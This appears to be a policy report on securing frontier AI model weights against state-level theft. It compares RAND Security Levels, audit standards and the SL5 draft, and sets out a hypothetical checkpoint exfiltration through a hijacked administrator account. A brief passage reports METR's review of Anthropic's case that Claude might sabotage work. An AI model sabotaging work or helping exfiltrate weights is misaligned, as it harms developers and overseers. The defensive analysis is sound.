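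Even when audits cover a type of attack well, a state may have a stronger version of it. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed. An auditor can check how quickly a company installs fixes, but no fix exists for a zero-day. According to RAND, a zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An earlier RAND study found that half of them stayed secret for at least five years after an attacker's developer found them.

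RAND also treats access to many zero-days at once as a separate route of attack, because it changes what a defender needs. An attacker with two zero-days might break into the network and then get stuck, while one with 50 could also disable the monitoring software and get through several further defenses. China requires researchers to report new flaws to the state, so its intelligence services probably have a large supply. AI has made flaws easier to find since RAND made its estimates in 2024, so lesser attackers may now be more capable than RAND estimated.

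Audits are similarly limited against human intelligence operations. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a background check on a researcher and provided security training, but not what the researcher would do if a foreign government threatened relatives in their home country.

RAND stresses that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a developer defends well against eight of the nine categories, a state attacker could still use the ninth.

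### What RAND asks for at the higher levels

RAND used these routes to decide which measures belong at each Security Level. It placed a measure at the lowest level where the matching attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks, then adjusted the lists with its experts. At the three highest levels, the lists also include existing standards.

| Level | Existing standard named | Protection of the weights | People and testing | Independent layers of security |
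|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | SP 800-171, and later CMMC Level 3 | A few centrally managed copies, which staff can use only in ways that make copying hard | An insider threat program; attacks by an elite outside team | Two |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Occasional tests of employees' integrity; repeated attempts to steal the weights | Four |
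| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use | Supervised access for everyone; an active search for zero-days | Eight |

FedRAMP High is only one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at SL4, on top of everything from SL1 to SL3, so this table doesn't show that a company with the authorization is at SL4. The other measures include vetting investors, auditing the source code of hardware, and giving the security team the power to refuse compromises. The measures also have to cover every system that holds the weights, which a FedRAMP review normally doesn't.

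One of RAND's proposals for SL3 would let researchers run any code they like on a machine that holds the weights, but limit how much data could leave it, so that the weights would be hard to steal. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. Some frontier models take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more, and one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model at that rate.

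However, a compressed or partial copy might work well enough for a thief. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, one researcher would need about eight years, and a spy who had taken over all 50 accounts would need two months. Under a stricter limit that RAND gives as an example, 400 kilobytes an hour for the whole server, the same theft would take more than 28 years.

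The growing number of layers is partly a response to attackers with many zero-days. If the layers were independent and an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and about 0.4% with eight. The layers are not independent if one administrator's account can switch them all off, because an attacker who takes over that account can bypass every layer.

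RAND's experts disagreed about how much of this is necessary. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data can work without seriously disrupting legitimate research. They agreed that confidential computing is valuable. With this technology, a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that even the server's administrator can't read. In mid-2024 it was not yet ready for everyday use with AI models.

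None of the standards in the table would be enough at SL5. RAND believes off-the-shelf products and standard practices cannot yet protect any company's internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the SL5 measures still need to be developed, and companies will probably need help from national security agencies to put all of them in place.

### Why training clusters don't fit the usual standards

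The most common security standards were written for ordinary offices and data centers. A cluster that trains a frontier model, by contrast, contains thousands of AI chips that constantly exchange partial results. It also regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, so that training can resume after a failure.

The gap analysis in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares these clusters with SOC 2, ISO 27001, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and several other standards. It covers only data centers that one company owns and uses to train frontier models, so its results may not apply to the servers that answer customers' queries.

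Companies traditionally inspect traffic as it enters and leaves their network. In a training cluster, an enormous amount of traffic moves between the machines inside it, and security software cannot inspect the traffic on the links between AI chips. An intruder already in the cluster may therefore be able to move a large file unnoticed.

Each server also has a small built-in computer that administrators use to restart the server, control how it boots and update its firmware, the low-level software in chips and other hardware. This computer works independently of the server's operating system, according to Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from NIST. Someone who broke into the network that connects these computers could take over much of the cluster. Malicious firmware can survive even when staff wipe a server and reinstall everything. Developers have little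 power to demand better firmware, because only a few companies sell the necessary hardware.

For theft of the weights, the standards' most important gap is in how they cover checkpoints. Engineers save checkpoints as backups because hardware in these clusters can fail every day or even every hour, but each one is also a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints or protection against tampering. A company could follow a standard's rules on backups and still give checkpoints, its most valuable files, only routine protection.

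The remaining gaps are in detecting attacks and protecting against signal leaks. Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up with a training cluster, and managers may hesitate to stop an expensive training run to investigate an alarm. Electronic equipment also gives off radio and other signals that a nearby spy may be able to read, but standards for unclassified sites rarely require enough protection against this.

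The standards have proved effective in the environments they were designed for, and many of their controls still apply to AI. A rule about closing old accounts, for example, is as useful on a training cluster as in an office. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's High baseline and adding what is missing. A good assessor might also fill some of the gaps, for example by asking who can copy checkpoints even if the standard doesn't mention them.

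Guo and Tomlinson agree that AI data centers lack established standards. Their draft, SP 800-239, is meant to prepare for such standards and builds on NIST's earlier work on supercomputer security. They recommend detailed logs of who uses each model, human approval for critical actions, and confidential computing. They also mention that some high-security data centers can limit how fast data enters and leaves.

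The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and staff to a related project. Guo and Tomlinson list insiders and tampered hardware among the main threats, but the draft doesn't give the full set of defenses against them. They are also too optimistic in saying that a "zero trust" approach, which checks every user and device continually, prevents theft of a model even if one component is compromised. It makes theft harder, but an attacker who controls a legitimate administrator's account may still pass the checks.

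SP 800-239 is an initial public draft, and its comment period ended on September 25, 2026. Private companies don't have to follow it, and nobody can yet be certified as meeting it because it contains analysis and advice instead of a list of requirements. Its influence may still grow. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, later became contract requirements.

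### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go further and have begun to write specific requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

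The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning it takes controls from that NIST catalog and adds stricter instructions. It has 43 control entries in ten families, such as access control and personnel security. It also has building rules based on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms where people handle the most sensitive secrets.

All but one of the 43 controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. About half are already in NIST's High baseline, and the draft makes those more demanding. The catalog therefore has more of the right controls than the baselines do. For example, it has included dual authorization for years, but none of the three baselines requires it. Much of the problem lies in which controls an authorization requires and how strictly it applies them.

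Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that developers have to plan years ahead. The task force based an earlier catalog on IL6, the Defense Department's rules for Secret data in the cloud, and will build the complete overlay on IL6 too. It evidently considers IL6 a good foundation but not sufficient for SL5.

Under the draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" would hold the weights. These are isolated groups of machines that run only software that staff have tested and digitally signed. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively. Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave each enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft does not specify the exact limit, and the method works only while the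 weights are much larger than the data that has to leave.

This isolation would give developers less flexibility. Microsoft, for example, connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train a model together. The draft would ban direct network links between enclaves and require staff to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make training across several sites infeasible, and ask for ideas for avoiding the problem.

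The rules for people are also strict. At least two specially vetted employees would have to be present whenever anyone was in the protected area, and everyone else would need an escort. Two people would have to approve critical operations involving the weights, though each developer would decide which operations count as critical. Employees would fill in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, but a company can't investigate them as thoroughly as the government. The authors are unsure whether private vetting could ever be good enough against the most capable states.

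Some of the technology the draft requires doesn't exist yet. It requires AI chips that protect the model weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly rely on the server's main processor for this protection, and chip makers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks. Because new chips take years to design, the draft recommends that developers negotiate with manufacturers now. Developers would also have to screen all outside data for content that might corrupt their models, but researchers don't yet know how to do this reliably.

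A developer could not use this design for a model that it sells over the internet, because the protected network has no public-facing parts. The design is mainly meant for a developer that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. Copies of a model like ChatGPT or Claude on servers that answer the public's queries would need some other protection.

The draft also wouldn't give outsiders a trustworthy credential, because the company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify the building. The authors list as an open question whether such self-certification means much compared with government accreditation.

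### One theft under three standards

Suppose a foreign intelligence service takes over the account of an administrator who manages storage for a training run. The spies copy the latest checkpoint to another server and send it out slowly, disguised as routine backups. The table compares the minimum protection each standard would require against this attack.

| Stage | SOC 2 | FedRAMP High | SL5 draft |
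|---|---|---|---|
| Is the checkpoint storage in scope? | Only if management includes it | Only if it is likely to handle or affect federal data | Yes, if the developer has designated the model for SL5 protection |
| Using the account | Login controls that the company chooses | Multi-factor login and limited privileges | The account works only inside a guarded site where nobody works alone |
| Copying the checkpoint | A second approver only if the company chose that control | Limited access and logging, but no general rule that a second person must approve | Two people must approve, including a specially vetted custodian, if the developer counts copying as a critical operation |
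| Sending it out | Monitoring that the company chooses | Analysis of network traffic for signs of secret copying | No outside connection, and a hardware limit on data leaving the enclave |

Under SOC 2, the theft could succeed even if the company followed all of its own rules. If management had left the training cluster out of the audit, the accountants might never have looked at the storage.

FedRAMP High would give the defenders a better chance of noticing the transfer, if the authorization covered the storage. But the monitoring software or an analyst would have to flag the transfer as theft. Spies who control a real administrator's account know what normal backups look like and can imitate them.

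The SL5 draft depends less on anyone noticing an attack. The spies would probably need a second approver, a way to run unsigned software, and a way to get a huge file off a network with no outside connection. They might still succeed if two employees worked together, if someone had tampered with the chips before delivery, or if they stole the physical media that staff use for large transfers. These plans are much more expensive and risky than taking over one account.

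Much of the difference comes from the first row. If a company chose to include its checkpoint storage in a SOC 2 audit and listed dual authorization as a control, the accountants would test whether two people had approved each copy. The audit would then be useful evidence about this theft, even though the SOC 2 criteria don't require the control.

### What a comparison on paper can't show

These comparisons concern minimum requirements, which a company may far exceed. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic said that it had introduced two-person authorization for access to its weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifically requires these measures, so the gap between SOC 2 and SL5 does not show how far Anthropic is from SL5.

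When a standard doesn't require a protection, a certificate is little evidence that the company has it and no evidence that the company lacks it. An outsider who reads only the standards can easily assume that a certified developer has nothing better than the minimum.

A company can also meet a strict requirement with a control that doesn't work, like Microsoft's faulty check on login tokens. Nobody could have found that flaw by comparing lists of controls.

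RAND's lists and the SL5 draft have a similar weakness, because nobody has tested these expert proposals in full against a top-priority state operation. Meeting every item might not be enough to stop such an operation, and some items might add cost without much security. To learn how well a developer protects its weights, someone has to examine its systems or try to break into them.

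## Expert estimates and direct tests of AI developers' security

Several people have estimated which of RAND's Security Levels the frontier developers have reached. None puts a developer at SL5, and the newest estimates put the leading developers at about SL3. That level should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but not a foreign intelligence service.

### Who made the estimates

Jeffrey Ladish gave an early estimate in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, when its security team was two people, both part-time. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen members. Ladish's "informed guess" was that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, able to stop most opportunistic attackers but perhaps not a group like Lapsus$. In 2022 Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords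 from the chip maker Nvidia. The group got in by tricking people and didn't need any undiscovered software flaws.

In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated in the FAR.AI talk *Security* that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much less secure. She noted that these levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which then had about 40 members from across the industry.

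The August 2025 AI Lab Watch post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* assessed individual companies' security using their public claims. It guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented SL2, and calls xAI's claim to be safe from motivated non-state attackers "very implausible". Anthropic claimed to be well protected against organized criminals, but its standard did not cover employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. This is a serious gap because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and an outside hacker can take over an insider's account.

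*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a spring 2026 article, judges the frontier developers to be broadly at SL3. It also finds that Anthropic had adopted some measures that RAND lists for SL4, such as letting machines run only approved programs.

The same article describes three lapses at Anthropic in March and April 2026. The company accidentally exposed source code for its programming tool Claude Code. A badly configured publishing system revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Unauthorized users then reached that model through a contractor's access. These were fairly basic mistakes, though none was a theft of weights. Because the levels are cumulative, a company with weak basics isn't really at SL3, even if it has some SL4 measures.

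The latest figure comes from the RAND assessments that the Financial Times reported in December 2026.

| Date | Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most developers between SL2 and SL3 | An outsider's guess, two years after leaving Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; perhaps a few starting SL4; some much lower | Personal estimate by someone who works with developers |
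| August 2025 | AI Lab Watch | OpenAI slightly above SL2; Google DeepMind's claim of SL2 credible | The companies' public claims |
| Spring 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Developers broadly at SL3 | Public documents and news reports |
| December 2026 | People familiar with RAND's assessments | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | According to Anthropic, RAND had no access to its internal systems |

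The five estimates are weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be. Ladish had discussed the subject with RAND's researchers, and two of the others relied on public documents. Some of the estimators also campaign for stronger security, which might make them more pessimistic. The developers' own security staff know the most, but they rarely say anything so specific in public.

### How the estimates fit with the credentials

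The estimates are compatible with all the credentials the developers hold. A company at SL2 or SL3 should be able to pass a SOC 2 examination, get an ISO 27001 certificate and run a cloud service that meets FedRAMP's Moderate baseline. Both the credentials and the estimates suggest that ordinary security controls mostly work.

The credentials and the reported assessments differ on protection against state attackers. By late 2026, Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and models in Amazon's Top Secret regions, and OpenAI had a model on a classified supercomputer. If such credentials showed that a developer could keep a state from stealing its model weights, both companies should be at SL4 or above, but the reported assessments put them at or just below SL3.

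Google's cloud business already had the main private and federal credentials when Google DeepMind described the protection of its model weights as SL2. SL2 may have been a minimum that the company exceeded, but Google claimed much less protection for its weights than someone might have guessed from the cloud credentials.

### Why RAND rates federal authorization "medium"

A different RAND team has studied how to get developers to improve their security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It also examines existing compliance regimes, including FedRAMP, the Pentagon's DFARS clause, and the rules for nuclear plants, health records and payment cards.

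They then sketched four approaches for AI developers and rated the security that each would achieve:

- Standards set and enforced by law: high
- Authorization of developers for federal use: medium
- Certification run by the industry: medium-low
- Self-regulation with voluntary help from the government: low

The "medium" rating is for a hypothetical program, not for FedRAMP as it exists. A new branch of FedRAMP would authorize the developer itself and set requirements based on how agencies use its models. The lowest tier would correspond to SL1 through SL3 and the middle tier to SL4. The top tier, for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data, would correspond to SL5.

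The authorization program's top tier is stricter on paper than the law Mitch and colleagues sketch, whose toughest standards generally aim for SL3 and SL4. They rate the program lower than the law because developers could opt out. A developer that found SL5 too expensive could choose the lowest tier or stop selling to the government. Officials would also have a reason to keep the requirements acceptable to developers, since agencies want the best models.

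A law could cover every developer that trains models above a certain size, whether or not it has government customers. In the version Mitch and colleagues describe, developers of the largest models would face inspections and break-in tests by government teams, and fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million. Mitch and colleagues therefore expect that only a law like this would set and enforce standards that could stop state attackers.

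Mitch and colleagues point out that today's authorizations can leave out the systems where developers build their models, so the authorizations probably deserve a lower rating than the imagined program.

Their case studies also show that poor compliance checks can let companies with serious weaknesses get certified. Under the payment card rules, companies use scanning tools to show that they have no known flaws, but independent researchers found that some of these tools missed such flaws.

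The ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on how secure regulated organizations are to say firmly which regimes work best, and they interviewed few current employees of AI developers. They also acknowledge that a law could encourage companies to do only the minimum, and that regulators might not understand the technology well enough to write good rules.

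### What direct evidence would look like

The most convincing evidence would come from testers who tried to steal the weights using a state's methods. Testing security with a real attacker's methods is called adversary emulation. Several US government teams do it, including teams at the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the military services. Some use classified intelligence about how countries such as China and Russia operate.

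Government teams can also run longer tests. CISA once spent eight months testing a civilian federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months, according to Mitch and colleagues. A longer test gives the testers time to get in, stay hidden and look for a route to other systems, as a real intelligence service would.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposes security tests every three months, led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The testers would use previously unknown software flaws, break into buildings and deceive staff. They would also receive an employee's login details, to see how much damage a disloyal insider could do. Nevo, the first author of RAND's report on model weights, argues that commercial testers can't reproduce the most advanced methods that states use. Nevo also believes that no existing facility can make full use of frontier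 AI while protecting it from a top-priority operation by a leading state.

A break-in test shows whether one team found one way in. An independent review against a Security Level would be broader. The reviewers would list every system that holds a copy of the weights and check RAND's measures on each, choosing for themselves where to look. It would be best to do both, because reviewers might find a missing protection that no test team had exploited, but they could also approve a control that looks sound and doesn't work.

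Staff and suppliers need separate tests. Testers could send employees convincing fake messages, pose as recruiters or offer a staged bribe. The government could also check people with access to the weights against its intelligence files. It did something similar for chemical plants, and found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. For AI developers, Mitch and colleagues suggest giving the company a pass or fail for each person. To test suppliers, specialists could take apart a sample of delivered hardware and look for tampering.

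Government testing teams have limited capacity, since CISA's teams lost staff in early 2025 and the Pentagon's are already in heavy demand. Developers may also hesitate to let officials into their networks, because the testers would see trade secrets and might find weaknesses that prompt new regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a joint exercise, in which the developer's defenders watch the attack and learn from it as it happens.

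### What has been made public

Mitch and colleagues found that newer companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI appeared, in some cases, to have outsiders test their networks periodically. Published results of such tests are hard to find. The RAND assessments reported in the Financial Times are the closest known example of an independent review against a Security Level, but they became public through a leak that did not include their full scope or methods.

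Some reviews of other risks have been more open. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was unlikely to sabotage people's work. Anthropic let the reviewers see an unredacted version, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and they found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

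METR was more critical of a second document, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that the document did not adequately support that claim. An outside reviewer can therefore get confidential access and still publish criticism of the developer's claims.

Neither review tested whether someone could steal the weights. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes a section on weight security, but that is the company's own account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on external review and redactions. But the trust that can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports had not requested one for the August edition, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

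### The four AI Assurance Levels

When a review does appear, readers need to know how much the reviewers could see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and coauthors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to indicate this. The levels describe how confident the auditors can be, not how secure the company is, so auditors at AAL-3 could conclude with high confidence that a developer's security is terrible.

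| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through an API, plus limited internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, internal records, and staff from several departments | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
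| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027, with quick investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, with quick investment |

Brundage and coauthors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An AAL-2 audit of model weight security should reveal basic failures of security controls in the systems it covers, but it could still miss an unprotected copy of the weights on a research system that the auditors didn't sample.

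Even AAL-1 was rare when Brundage and coauthors wrote. Most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, and they seldom got more than a few weeks. They mainly studied what the models could do. When they tested security, they usually checked whether users could get around a model's safeguards. Brundage and coauthors warn that checking only the product can badly underestimate the risk of theft.

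They judged the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, infeasible because much of the necessary technology was not ready. At AAL-3, auditors would need to account for how the company uses its computing power, so that it couldn't hide a major training run. They would also need automatic monitoring that detects important changes between inspections. At AAL-4, auditors couldn't take the company's logs or hardware on trust, so they would need records that nobody can secretly alter and chips that can prove which software they are running.

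It is also hard to give auditors deep access without creating a new way for secrets to leak. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the company, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

METR's two 2026 reviews seem closest to AAL-1, since each dealt with a particular risk argument and relied on material Anthropic supplied. There is no clear public example yet of an AAL-2 audit of a developer's weight security, although Brundage and coauthors thought audits at that level would be possible by mid-2026. Some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and might benefit if such audits became common. That is a reason to check their cost estimates and timelines, but it doesn't undermine their point that auditors can't vouch for what they haven't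 seen.

### Objections and replies

Published results could help attackers, for example by naming a faulty login system or an unguarded copy of the weights. Developers can avoid much of this risk by fixing the problems first and publishing only a summary, while giving the full report to their boards and perhaps regulators. Readers then have to trust that the company hasn't cut out the bad news. METR's review of the sabotage report shows one way to reassure them, because METR saw the full version and discussed the redactions publicly.

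A summary that gives only the Security Level, the systems covered and the date would probably help the public more than it would help spies. It could still reveal which developer is the easiest target, but a capable intelligence service can find that out by probing the companies itself, while customers and legislators can't.

Thiergart may well have good information, but the estimate also rests on private knowledge, so readers can't check it. Estimators could make their estimates easier to check by naming the systems they have seen and the measures they believe are missing. If that would be unsafe, an auditor could examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion.

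Another objection is that passing a test shows only that a developer resisted the kind of attacker the testers imitated. In the invented example of 1,000 developers, 200 could resist a state. If all 200 passed a test that imitated criminals, and 60% of the other 800 did too, a developer that passed would have about a 29% chance of being able to resist a state (200 out of 680), up from 20%. If the testers imitated a state instead, and all 200 still passed but only 10% of the others did, the chance would be about 71% (200 out of 280). An ordinary credential raised it to only 20.7%. Test reports should therefore always describe the attacker that the testers imitated.

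Even the best test can't include everything a real attacker might do. Government testers won't threaten an employee's family, and they are unlikely to spend years getting a spy hired. They can partly make up for this by starting with an insider's login details, as Nevo suggests, to see what an attacker could do once such an operation had succeeded. They also need to repeat the test regularly, because a developer may change its network or move its weights soon after passing.
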